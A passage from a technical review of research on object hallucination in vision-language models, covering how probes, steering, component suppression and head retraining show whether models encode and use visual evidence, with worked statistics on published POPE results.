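Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, asked the same question about other visual skills. Their six tasks included estimating depth and finding the point in one image that corresponds to a marked point in another. A direct readout of the vision encoder did well on these tasks, while the full models often performed near chance.

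In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the failures. The first was that the language model gradually degrades the visual information. They probed the visual representations at every layer and got accuracy similar to the vision model's, so degradation could not explain them. The second was sensitivity to the prompt. They tuned 1, 5 or 10 extra vectors at the start of the input to find a better prompt, which helped a little, with hardly any gain after the first few vectors. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Fine-tuning the language model improved the answers most and also did most to reduce its biases towards particular multiple-choice options.

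None of the six tasks tests object presence, so the evidence is indirect. But depth and correspondence depend on local detail, and a language model that preserves such detail in every layer is unlikely to lose the information that a dog is in the foreground. The inference is weaker for an object that covers only one or two image patches.

Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's image values were best for outlining objects at layers 14 and 15 and got much worse after that. On the correspondence tests, performance peaked earlier, after layers 7 to 10, and fell more gradually. They suggest that the later layers shift to producing text.

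Both results can be true because values are a projection of the state and can lose information that the state keeps. This loss limits what text positions can read from the image in late layers, but they may already have read that information in earlier layers. The gradual fall from 100% to 94.92% in LLaVA-1.5's image tokens is consistent with this and is probably harmless.

### What a large decline looks like

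The steepest fall in probe accuracy inside a language model was in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when Sethuraman and colleagues probed for whether a video was playing forwards or backwards.

| Stage | Probe accuracy | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | 73.1% | 46% |
| Projector | 71.3% | 43% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 32% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 36% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 3% |
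| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 6% |

Between layers 9 and 18, almost all the information that the probe could use disappears. There is no comparable loss for the presence of a nearby pedestrian, or even for the masked dogs, where the loss is nine images out of 177. The decline also goes with a characteristic error, in which models often describe a reversed video as if it were playing forwards. For example, they describe a candle that grows back as one that melts. Sethuraman and colleagues infer that learned expectations about events override what the encoder recorded.

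They contrast this with camera motion, where a probe had to choose between zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right. Guessing would score 25%. The probe reached 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% at every later stage. These low, flat scores suggest that the encoder never made the information accessible, though it could be encoded in a more complicated way that a linear probe can't detect.

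For the direction of time, the fall could still mean that the information had moved on from the last visual token, the only position probed inside the language model. The models' wrong descriptions make this less likely, but a probe on the last token of the prompt would be needed to tell whether the language model erased the direction or whether it reached that token without affecting the answer.

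## When the model answers wrongly, does a probe still get it right?

Most comparisons between probes and answers average over a whole test set. To explain a hallucination, researchers need the probe's accuracy on the images that the model gets wrong, because a probe that is right on 95% of all images may still be wrong on those.

### What two averages leave open

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions about forks, and a probe is right about 950 of the same images. These totals leave a range for each combination of outcomes:

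| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe right | 850 to 900 | 50 to 100 |
| Probe wrong | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |

The probe may be right on all 100 of the model's errors or on only half of them. If the model's error rate is *m* and the probe's is *e*, the probe is right on at least 1 − *e*/*m* of the model's errors. If both are 95% accurate, this minimum is zero. The minimum is useful only when the probe is much more accurate than the model. For example, Theodoridis and colleagues' last-token probes for traffic barrels must have been right on at least 97% of the four least accurate models' errors.

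A probe on the last token may fail where the model fails because the token's final state contains the model's answer, as a score along a fixed direction. If the model answers 95% of the training questions correctly, a probe can score 95% by learning that direction, but it will then repeat all of the model's mistakes. A probe on the encoder can't copy the answer, but it may do poorly on the same small or blurred objects.

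Researchers can detect whether a probe copies the model's answer with a test set of four equal groups: images with and without the object, each split by whether the model answered "Yes" or "No". The model is right on half of these images, so a probe that copies its answers scores 50%, the same as guessing. Weighting the training images so that the four groups count equally means copying doesn't help the probe during training either.

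*Read Before You Use* (2026) compares probe results with answers for Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered questions using a store of earlier images and text. Its "read probes" are extra questions, rather than classifiers, that check whether the model can pick out the relevant evidence. Depending on the store, the model passed this check but got the main question wrong in 29% to 32% of cases, and failed both in 21% to 22%. In another 8% to 10%, it failed the check but answered the main question correctly, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model had read the evidence.

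### Why hallucinations and misses need separate scores

The object is always absent in a hallucination and always present in a miss, so a probe that never detects forks is right about every fork hallucination, and a probe that always predicts "present" is right about every miss.

On the 177 masked-dog photographs of Li, Zhou and colleagues, the least accurate image-token probe was wrong on 9 and the model on 34, so the probe must have been right on at least 25 of the model's 34 hallucinations. But always predicting "absent" would have been right on all 34, which limits what these photographs can show.

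A probe's score on hallucinations becomes informative when compared with its score on matching images that contain the object. If a model hallucinates a fork in a photograph edited to remove one, the original photograph is the natural match. Another useful comparison is with fork-free photographs on which the model correctly answers "No". If the probe were right on 95% of those but only 60% of the hallucinations, that would show that the evidence is weaker where the model fails.

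### Two tests of CLIP with opposite verdicts

Jing and colleagues and Ren and colleagues each tested CLIP zero-shot in POPE's random setting and found an accuracy of about 83%. Jing and colleagues attributed hallucinations to the encoder, but Ren and colleagues concluded that it was not the cause.

Jing and colleagues tested every kind of POPE question, with equal numbers of present and absent objects. CLIP's 83.3% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show how CLIP does on LLaVA's errors. The larger LLaVA was right 91.3% of the time, so it made about half as many errors as CLIP, and CLIP could have been wrong on all of the questions LLaVA got wrong or on none of them.

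Ren and colleagues tested only questions on which LLaVA-1.5 had failed, which is the right place to look. Their scores fit only if most of those questions name a present object, and the exact share π follows from the accuracy *A* (83.01%), the precision *P* (83.71%) and the recall *R* (98.33%). CLIP's misses make up (1 − *R*)π of all questions and its false "Yes" answers make up *R*π(1 − *P*)/*P*, so

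π × [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*] = 1 − *A*

The bracket is 0.208, so π = 0.170/0.208, or about 82%. The counts below are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the reported scores; the paper does not give them.

| | CLIP: "Yes" | CLIP: "No" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object present (LLaVA missed it) | 411 | 7 | 418 |
| Object absent (LLaVA hallucinated it) | 80 | 14 | 94 |

So CLIP was right on only 15% of the questions where LLaVA had really hallucinated.

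The paper also reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has a precision of 92.13% and a recall of 72.80% in the random setting, which has 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects. These figures imply about 408 misses and 93 false "Yes" answers, almost the same numbers as in the table, so the sample is almost certainly all of LLaVA's wrong answers.

| | Jing and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
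| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | POPE's random setting | LLaVA-1.5's errors in that setting |
| Share naming a present object | 50% | about 82% |
| CLIP's accuracy | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Score for always answering "Yes" | 50% | about 82% |
| CLIP's accuracy corrected for chance | 67% | 7% |

On the 94 real hallucinations, CLIP's test gave the same wrong answer as LLaVA 80 times. This undermines the argument that the encoder is not at fault, but it is weak evidence that the encoder is at fault. CLIP answered "Yes" to 96% of the 512 questions, which suggests a very low similarity cut-off, though the paper does not state it. The test also uses a pooled vector that LLaVA never receives. CLIP answered "No" far more often for absent objects (15%) than for present ones (2%), so its vectors contain some information about whether an object is present.

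Up to a third of LLaVA's 418 misses may also be annotation errors. Neuhaus and Hein found that about 140 of POPE's "Yes" labels (9.3%) are wrong, and LLaVA was correct wherever it answered "No" to one of those questions.

Sampling may also cause some of the errors. Ren and colleagues' baseline samples each answer from the model's probabilities instead of taking the likelier one, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 80% is still wrong one time in five. LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score in this test was 81.3, compared with 87.3 on the same setting in another evaluation, although differences in the prompt may explain part of the gap.

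When LLaVA answers wrongly, its output probabilities are closer to the ones it gives without an image, and the paper takes this as evidence that the language model is at fault. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 1.20 when LLaVA was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. But the two would also be closer if the encoder supplied no usable evidence, because the language model would have only the question to go on.

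Their remedy, which pushes the output away from the text-only probabilities, gives more direct evidence. By the same arithmetic, it reduced LLaVA's false "Yes" answers from about 93 to 32 and its misses from 408 to 358. The remedy adds no information about the image, so the output probabilities probably already contained evidence against many of the hallucinated objects. But part of the gain may come from sharper probabilities, which reduce how often the model randomly picks the less likely answer.

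Newer models can have even fewer hallucinations among their errors. Ren and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in POPE's random setting imply about 481 misses and only 8 false "Yes" answers. Estimating a probe's accuracy on hallucinations to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 385 hallucinations. At LLaVA-1.5's rate, collecting that many would require over 6,000 questions about absent objects, while POPE's random setting has 1,500.

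### How many errors had the evidence?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a model answers wrongly even though its states contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of an object, for example "What is the color of the car?", and listed the possible answers. The 6,074 photographs came from a dataset annotated with each object's position and attributes.

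Let φ be 1 if the states contain enough evidence for the right answer and 0 if they do not. The quantity to estimate is

μ = P(φ = 1 | the model errs)

Veikherman and colleagues call these errors "visual-utilization failures", and the remaining 1 − μ "visual-representation failures". Since nobody can observe φ, they use a probe in its place and count the errors in which the probe finds the evidence. If the right answer is "yellow", their probe works as follows:

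1. At every layer of the language model, take the image tokens that cover the object and multiply each one by the language-model head. This ranks all the words in the vocabulary.
2. For each token, calculate the share of competing color words that rank below "yellow".
3. Average these shares over the object's tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. Feed these numbers to a logistic regression trained to predict whether the annotators gave the object that attribute.

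The probe has about 30 inputs, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on one of LLaVA's states, so it has little room to memorise. Another probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as encoded only if both probes find it. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. There, the object probe reads the attention from the object's name to its region, which is closer to measuring how the model uses the image than what the image tokens contain.

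Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds on μ. They edit each image in two ways that should not change the right answer. One adds noise to the object, to weaken the evidence, and the other blurs everything around it, to make the object stand out. Among the model's errors, let *n* be the share in which the probe finds no evidence in the original image, and *n*₋ the share after adding noise. Let *f* = 1 − *n* be the share in which it finds evidence in the original, and *f*₊ the share after blurring the surroundings. Then

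1 − *n*/*n*₋ ≤ μ ≤ *f*/*f*₊

The lower bound assumes that when the evidence is missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does in the noisy images. A share 1 − μ of the errors lack evidence, so *n* is at least *n*₋(1 − μ), which rearranges to the bound. The upper bound assumes that when the evidence is present, the probe finds it at least as often as it does in the images with blurred surroundings.

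Suppose a model makes 200 errors, and the probe finds evidence in 160 of them. With noise added, the probe finds no evidence in 160 of the 200, and with the surroundings blurred, it finds evidence in 180. Then *n* is 0.2, *n*₋ is 0.8, *f* is 0.8 and *f*₊ is 0.9. The share of errors with encoded evidence lies between 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% and 0.8/0.9 = 89%.

The last column below follows from the reported estimates and bounds.

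| Model | Errors with encoded evidence | Lower bound | Noisy errors with no evidence found (*n*₋) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% | about 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% | about 77% |

The upper bound is less useful because blurring the surroundings barely helped the probe. It raised detection among LLaVA's errors only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so μ could be as high as about 97%.

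The assumption behind the lower bound could fail if the probe uses shortcuts. If the model's states identify a banana but not its color, they might still rank "yellow" highly because most bananas are yellow, and the probe would detect evidence that isn't there. Heavy enough noise hides the banana as well as its color, so the rate at which the probe finds nothing when evidence is missing would be too high when measured on noisy images. If the true rate for LLaVA were 40% instead of 69%, the lower bound would fall to 61%.

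The lower bound also depends on the amount of noise. At Veikherman and colleagues' highest noise level, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, which would have raised the bound above 80%. They therefore chose a more cautious, moderate level at which people could still recognise the object.

They also tested whether the probe could predict which errors are easy to correct. Increasing the attention from the question to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but about three-quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained. In the other group, the probe may have missed some evidence, or some of the corrected answers may have been lucky guesses.

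All of these questions concern attributes of objects that are in the image. The object probe was trained to distinguish an object's region from the rest of the same photograph, so it never saw a photograph without the object. The paper proposes extending the method to questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" by using the whole image and labels for presence, but does not test this. The extension is straightforward for misses but harder for hallucinations, because there is no object to add noise to or highlight, and a probe that finds no evidence of a bicycle supports the right answer. A new estimate would need different edits, such as adding the object.

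### Three-legged ostriches

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied cases where the image contradicts what the model has learned to expect, such as a picture of an ostrich edited to have three legs. They used 197 pairs of original and edited images and asked the same question about both images in a pair, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the original images, but for only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit.

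At each layer, a small network with two hidden layers took the last token's state as input and assigned a probability to each count from 1 to 9. Zhou and colleagues trained these probes only on separate photographs that the model had counted correctly. The right count and the model's answer are the same on those photographs, so a probe could learn to predict either. Because the two differ on the edited images, testing there shows which one each layer's probe matches.

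In many failures, the probe predicted the true count from the middle layers before switching to the familiar count in the late layers. Zhou and colleagues looked at edited images for which the model gave the familiar count. They counted a success if the probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer before the familiar count took over, using only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs. The probe succeeded in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

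These percentages could be too high, because a success at any one of several layers is enough to pass the test, and some successes will occur by chance. Counting how often a number that is neither true nor familiar passes the same test would give an estimate of how many. The percentages could also be too low, because the probes were never trained on images that the model got wrong and may miss the count if the model encodes it differently in those images.

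Zhou and colleagues examined when the edit affects the answer by comparing how much it moved the probe towards the new count with how much it moved the model's output. The relationship was weak in layers 12 to 23 of the smaller Qwen, where a shift of one standard deviation in the probe's score went with a change of 0.12 in the output score, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35.

They also copied the last token's state from the run with the edited image into the run with the original, one layer at a time. Copying had little effect before layer 27, where attention abruptly increased the effect. However, later layers could still read the original image's tokens, which may have overwritten the copied state, so a weak effect in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information there.

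The same paper gradually blurs the images to look for right answers that may not depend on the visual evidence. On the corrected POPE labels of Neuhaus and Hein, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, which hides the outlines of objects. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right. The model did not necessarily ignore the original images, though. If it answers "No" whenever it can't detect the object, all its original "No" answers, most of which were correct, would stay the same under the blur. The 56.8% accuracy is close to what always answering "No" would score on the corrected random setting.

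### Probes that predict errors

Some probes learn to predict whether the model's answer is wrong instead of whether the object is present. Others learn which objects the model will mention, like the one in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*. The three kinds have different labels for the same images:

| Probe predicts | Dog, model says "Yes" | Dog, "No" (miss) | No dog, "Yes" (hallucination) | No dog, "No" |
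| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whether a dog is present | yes | yes | no | no |
| the model's answer | yes | no | yes | no |
| whether the answer is wrong | no | yes | yes | no |

When a model is asked whether an object is present, its answer is wrong if it disagrees with the object's actual presence. This is an exclusive-or, which a linear classifier can't compute from two numbers that encode presence and the answer separately. A linear probe trained to detect errors might therefore fail on yes-or-no questions even if the model's hidden state encodes both. Training one error probe on "Yes" answers and another on "No" answers avoids the problem, because every wrong "Yes" is about an absent object and every wrong "No" is about a present one.

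*VIB-Probe* instead uses a nonlinear network that reads the outputs of all attention heads in every layer. On LLaVA-1.5's answers to POPE, it reached an AUC of 96.5%, compared with 77.4% for a score based only on how uncertain the output probabilities are. On captions of MSCOCO photographs, its AUC was 75.2%.

A probe trained to predict the model's errors can score well without any evidence about the object. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 200 of them about blurred photographs. It is right on 60% of the blurred ones and 97.5% of the rest, so it makes 80 errors on blurred photographs and 20 on the others. A probe that detects only blur has an AUC of 83% for predicting these errors. But reversing the answers it flags would fix 80 errors and introduce 120 new ones, because blur shows that a question is difficult without indicating its answer. If reversing the flagged answers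 improves accuracy on held-out images, the probe has evidence about which answer is right.

An object mentioned in a caption is an error if it is absent from the image, so predicting errors in captions amounts to predicting absence. *CLOSE* (2026) scores each mention from the model's state at the first token of the object's name. Linear probes trained with labels did best at 40% to 60% of the model's depth, and a scorer trained without human labels reached 90% to 94% of their performance.

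The model's middle layers often contain a sign of a hallucination even when the model, if asked, says the object is there. Across eight groups of data, *CLOSE* ranked 68% to 82% of these confirmed hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also confirmed. Both rates use the same cut-off, so a tendency to call everything absent cannot explain the difference.

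That sign may come from the text as well as the image. When the model writes "fork", its state also reflects the words before it, and a probe could learn to give a high risk score to a fork mentioned after plates and a table. To separate the two sources, a researcher could add a fork to the photograph, feed the model the same caption and check whether the risk score falls.

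## Does the model use the information that probes find?

If a probe can detect a fork from the last token's state, that state differs between images with and without a fork, but the model's answer may not depend on the difference. Suppose two numbers in the state indicate whether the image contains a fork. The first is +1 for every image with a fork and −1 for every image without one. The second is a copy of the first that has the wrong sign for one image in five. If the language-model head uses only the second number, the model is right 80% of the time, while a probe that uses the first is always right.

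### Ways to test for use

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its internal states and see whether its output changes. The simplest change uses the probe's own direction. If *ŵ* is that direction scaled to length 1, they can add it to a state or remove it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*ŵ* (add)

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ* (remove)

If adding the direction makes the model mention a fork, the later layers respond to that direction. They might respond to it even if it never varies in ordinary images, so α has to be compared with the natural difference between images with and without forks. The effect also has to be compared with the effect of adding random directions of the same length. If the state contains a second copy of the evidence, removing the direction may change nothing, even though the model normally uses both copies.

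Copying a state from one image's run into another's, as in the test with three-legged ostriches, uses a state that the model produces, so its size is realistic. But the copy transfers all the information in that state, not just information about the fork. Counterfactual images mostly remove this problem. A researcher can also copy only the part along the probe's direction, by adding ((*h*_A − *h*_B) · *ŵ*)*ŵ* to *h*_B.

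Finally, researchers can retrain one part of the model and freeze the rest. If accuracy rises, the frozen parts were already good enough to support better answers. This doesn't prove that the retrained part was at fault, since retraining one part can compensate for a fault in another.

### Steering with probe directions

Theodoridis and colleagues turned their probes for street scenes into steering directions. They averaged the weights of the ten probes trained at a layer, divided by the standard deviations used in standardising, and scaled the result to length 1:

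*s* = (*w*/*σ*) / ‖*w*/*σ*‖

They then asked the model to describe the image briefly and added α*s* to every image token at one layer, which was the first layer of the language model in their presence examples. They also steered with the difference between the counting probe's weights for "two" and "one".

They used 50 random close-range images per model and category and tried five values of α on each. A trial succeeded if at least one of the five descriptions changed as intended while the rest of the description stayed accurate. They excluded images whose original description did not mention the object.

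| Model | Pedestrian disappears | Barrel disappears | One pedestrian becomes two | One barrel becomes two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5 | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 48 | 30 of 50 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 20 of 47 |
| Qwen3-VL | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 | 34 of 46 | 35 of 49 |
| VST | 50 of 50 | 46 of 46 | 47 of 48 | 35 of 49 |
| VST with reinforcement learning | 50 of 50 | 38 of 38 | 36 of 46 | 29 of 45 |
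| DriveFusionQA | 40 of 40 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 38 | 0 of 5 |

The counting results are better evidence than the presence results that the model uses the direction. A short description can omit a pedestrian for many reasons, and five attempts per image make an omission more likely. Adding a second pedestrian is a more specific effect. In one example, Qwen3-VL described a man crossing a road before steering, and a man and a woman after. The appendix gives no success rate for random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect on presence depends on the probe.

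The presence test also started from images that contained the object and used descriptions instead of yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show that hallucinations come from a wrong value along the probe's direction. A researcher could test that by subtracting the barrel direction in scenes without a barrel for which the model answers "Yes".

A failed intervention is hard to interpret. Steering changed DriveFusionQA's pedestrian count in only 3 of 38 cases, although a probe on the model's last token counted pedestrians with 82.2% accuracy. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for driving may have made the output depend less on count information. But the model's answers to the counting question were 83.4% accurate, so it must use some information about the count. The steering may have used the wrong direction, layer or strength.

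Rajaram and colleagues found a clearer case of information that is decodable but apparently unused. In LLaVA-NeXT, linear probes on the averaged image tokens could identify the ImageNet class throughout the language model. They then set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Zeroing them in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. By then, the text positions had apparently received the necessary image information. However, the coherence score, assigned by another language model, measures only how well formed the text is, so a fluent description of the wrong object would also score well.

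They also steered the model with the difference between the average image tokens of two classes. For example, steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. The effect weakened in deeper layers, as expected if the model stops using the image tokens there.

### Editing with word vectors

In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) edited image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP to remove hallucinations, using directions taken from words instead of trained probes. They used the "logit lens", the same kind of word-probability score that Lai and colleagues tested on InstructBLIP, and took the highest probability of an object's name at any image token in any layer. Objects in the image usually scored higher than absent ones.

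To erase an object, they took the language model's internal vector *t* for its name and changed every image token *k* that had a positive dot product with it:

*k*′ = *k* − α (*k* · *t* / ‖*t*‖²) *t*

With α = 1, this removes the component along *t*. For LLaVA they used α = 3.5, which reverses the component and makes it 2.5 times as large, so the edit pushes against the word as well as removing it.

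On 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, editing out one object at a time removed 86.0% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9% of the real ones. For InstructBLIP, it removed 83.3% and 16.2%. Jiang and colleagues infer that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the image tokens.

Using the annotations to erase all of a caption's hallucinations at once removed 72.8% of the targeted objects from LLaVA's captions, but reduced the total number of hallucinated objects by only 23.3%. The edited captions must therefore have contained new hallucinations, about half as many as the original captions had. For InstructBLIP, 74.3% of the targeted objects disappeared and the total fell by 41.3%.

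In a more practical test on 500 photographs, they erased every object whose score was below a threshold, without using the annotations. Compared with ordinary beam search, this reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444 for LLaVA (23.8%) and from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP (25.7%).

The edit for LLaVA changed only the image tokens at layer 19, so later layers must still have been using those tokens while the model wrote its captions. This seems to conflict with Rajaram and colleagues' finding that image tokens hardly matter in late layers. Both findings could be right if zeroing the tokens leaves the sentences coherent but changes which objects they mention. Rajaram and colleagues also found that directions derived from words steered LLaVA-NeXT no better than random ones. Their task was to change the main subject of a picture, and the edits of Jiang and colleagues rarely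 affected real objects either.

### Suppressing components in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of the language model that cause false "Yes" answers. They used 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions per model and three kinds of run:

1. A clean run, with the normal image.
2. A corrupted run, with enough noise added to the image tokens to bring accuracy down to chance.
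3. A patched run, which repeats the corrupted run but restores the output of one component from the clean run. A component is the attention or the feed-forward part of one layer.

With Δ as the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, the effect of a component is

IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted

The "visual grounding pathway" consists of the components for which this effect was clearly larger on questions that the model answered correctly than on questions where it hallucinated. The "hallucination pathway" consists of the components for which it was clearly larger on the hallucinated questions, and had between 6 and 30 components.

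The comparison doesn't fully support these names. Restoring a component that strongly affects the answer tends to bring back the clean run's answer, which is wrong on hallucinated questions. Restoring any such component will therefore tend to help on questions the model answered correctly and hurt on hallucinated ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues report this reversal for the grounding pathway in all five models, but their selection rule made it likely in advance.

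A stronger test is to change the components and measure the effect on the model's answers. The researchers multiplied the outputs of the hallucination pathway by 0.25 or 0.5, using 100 questions to choose the setting. For LLaVA, they suppressed only the 10 strongest of its 30 components. Hallucination fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

The paper doesn't report recall for these runs, but it follows from accuracy and the false positive rate if half of the questions name a present object, as in POPE. Accuracy is then the average of recall and the true negative rate, so recall for Llama-3.2 before suppression is 2 × 84.8 − (100 − 18.4) = 88.0%.

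| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Implied recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 92% → 85% |

In Llama-3.2, the model with the 76% reduction, suppressing the components replaced hallucinations with misses almost one for one. Per 500 questions, hallucinations fell from 46 to 11 and misses rose from 30 to 66. The components influence the answer mainly by making "Yes" more likely, whether or not the object is there.

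The evaluation also calls for caution. LLaVA's 40% reduction is a difference of about four questions. Some of the accuracies, such as 84.6% and 86.4%, can't come from the 400 held-out questions that the paper describes. They are possible with 500 questions, which suggests that the scores for some models include the 100 questions used to choose the setting.

Controls show that the choice of components matters. Suppressing the same number of random components in three models raised hallucination slightly in two and by 7.2 points in Llama-3.2. Completely silencing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

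The researchers also tested the suppression on AMBER, a benchmark that includes questions about attributes and relations. It reduced false "Yes" answers about relations by 36% to 47% in three models and had less effect on those about attributes. They take this to mean that hallucinations about objects and relations share components. But in their AMBER tests the right answer was always "No", so a general shift towards "No" would also look like an improvement.

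Liu, Zhong and colleagues compared suppression with steering along probe directions. These probes predict whether the model is hallucinating, not whether the object is present. On average across the five models, steering cut the hallucination rate by 4.1 points and suppression cut it by 7.4. They conclude that no single direction captures the hallucination signal.

Tests on 100 questions with InternVL3-8B suggest that steering along the probe direction mainly shifts the model's answers toward "Yes" or "No". Without steering, the model made 10 hallucinations and 3 misses. The strongest steering toward "Yes" gave 37 hallucinations and 1 miss, and the strongest steering toward "No" gave 3 hallucinations and 11 misses.

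### Retraining only the head

After their masked-dog probes, Li, Zhou and colleagues attributed the hallucinations to the language-model head and built Obliviate, which retrains only the head, about 2% of the model's parameters. They had the model caption images from its own training data and collected the phrases that contained hallucinated objects. They then trained the head to make those phrases less likely, while also training it normally on correct text.

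On their 500 original and 500 masked photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved substantially. Its true negative rate rose from 49.0% to 84.2% and its F1 score from 77.44 to 82.91. They don't report recall after retraining, but they do report that the model answered "Yes" to 48.9% of the questions, so the counts follow:

1. The model answered "Yes" 489 times out of 1,000.
2. It was wrong on 15.8% of the 500 masked photographs, which gives 79 false "Yes" answers.
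3. The other 410 "Yes" answers were correct, so recall is 410/500 = 82.0%.
4. As a check, F1 = 2 × 410 / (489 + 500) = 82.91%, which matches the reported score.

Recall before retraining was 95.4%. The head therefore corrected 176 hallucinations and introduced 67 misses.

Signal-detection theory separates a better ability to tell two cases apart from a shift towards one answer. It assumes that each image gives the model a certain amount of evidence for the object. The evidence follows one normal distribution for images without the object and another, with a higher mean and the same spread, for images with it. The model answers "Yes" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two means, in units of the spread, is the sensitivity

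*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false "Yes" rate)

where *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but leaves *d*′ the same.

Before: *d*′ = *z*(0.954) − *z*(0.510) = 1.685 − 0.025 = 1.66

After: *d*′ = *z*(0.820) − *z*(0.158) = 0.915 + 1.003 = 1.92

Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.1%. Moving the cut-off alone could account for about 7.5 of these 10.9 points, because the best cut-off at the original sensitivity of 1.66 would give an accuracy of Φ(1.66/2), or about 79.7%. Sensitivity rose by 0.26, but this rise is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The rise could even be zero if the evidence varies about a third more among images with the object than among those without, because both results would then lie on the same ROC curve.

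The same calculation gives a mixed picture for the other models.

| Model | Recall | True negative rate | Sensitivity *d*′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 49.0% → 84.2% | 1.66 → 1.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 77.4% | 1.61 → 1.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% → 85.8% | 66.2% → 80.0% | 1.88 → 1.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% → 91.6% | 65.8% → 70.4% | 2.00 → 1.91 |
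| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% → 92.2% | 94.2% → 91.6% | 2.77 → 2.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% → 92.2% | 77.8% → 90.4% | 2.54 → 2.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 64.2% → 90.4% | 1.97 → 2.34 |

Smaller training runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B give the strongest evidence that retraining the head does more than move the cut-off. The best run, trained on 2,000 hallucinated captions and 8,000 ordinary examples, had an F1 of 87.38 and a true negative rate of 82.2%. These figures imply a recall of about 91%, a sensitivity of about 2.29 and an accuracy of about 87%. No cut-off could reach that accuracy at the original sensitivity.

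If that gain is real, the last token's final state contained evidence that the original head did not use, because the retrained head receives the same state for the same image and question. The cut-off shift is much weaker evidence about where the bias arises. Suppose an earlier layer adds the same vector *v* to the last token's state for every image. This raises the score for "Yes" relative to "No" by the constant (*w*(Yes) − *w*(No)) · *v*. A retrained head can cancel that constant, even though the bias came from the earlier layer.

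Li, Zhou and colleagues also retrained all layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which lowered F1 from 81.91 to 80.44, whereas retraining the head raised it to 83.38. The head is therefore a convenient place for a repair, but sensitivity in that model barely changed, so the comparison gives little evidence of where the fault lies. Zhang and colleagues got a far larger gain in image classification by retraining the projector with the head frozen.

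Obliviate reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a hallucinated object from 46.7% to 34.7%. The model's informativeness score on another benchmark stayed about the same (2.19 before, 2.20 after), which suggests that the model was not merely saying less.

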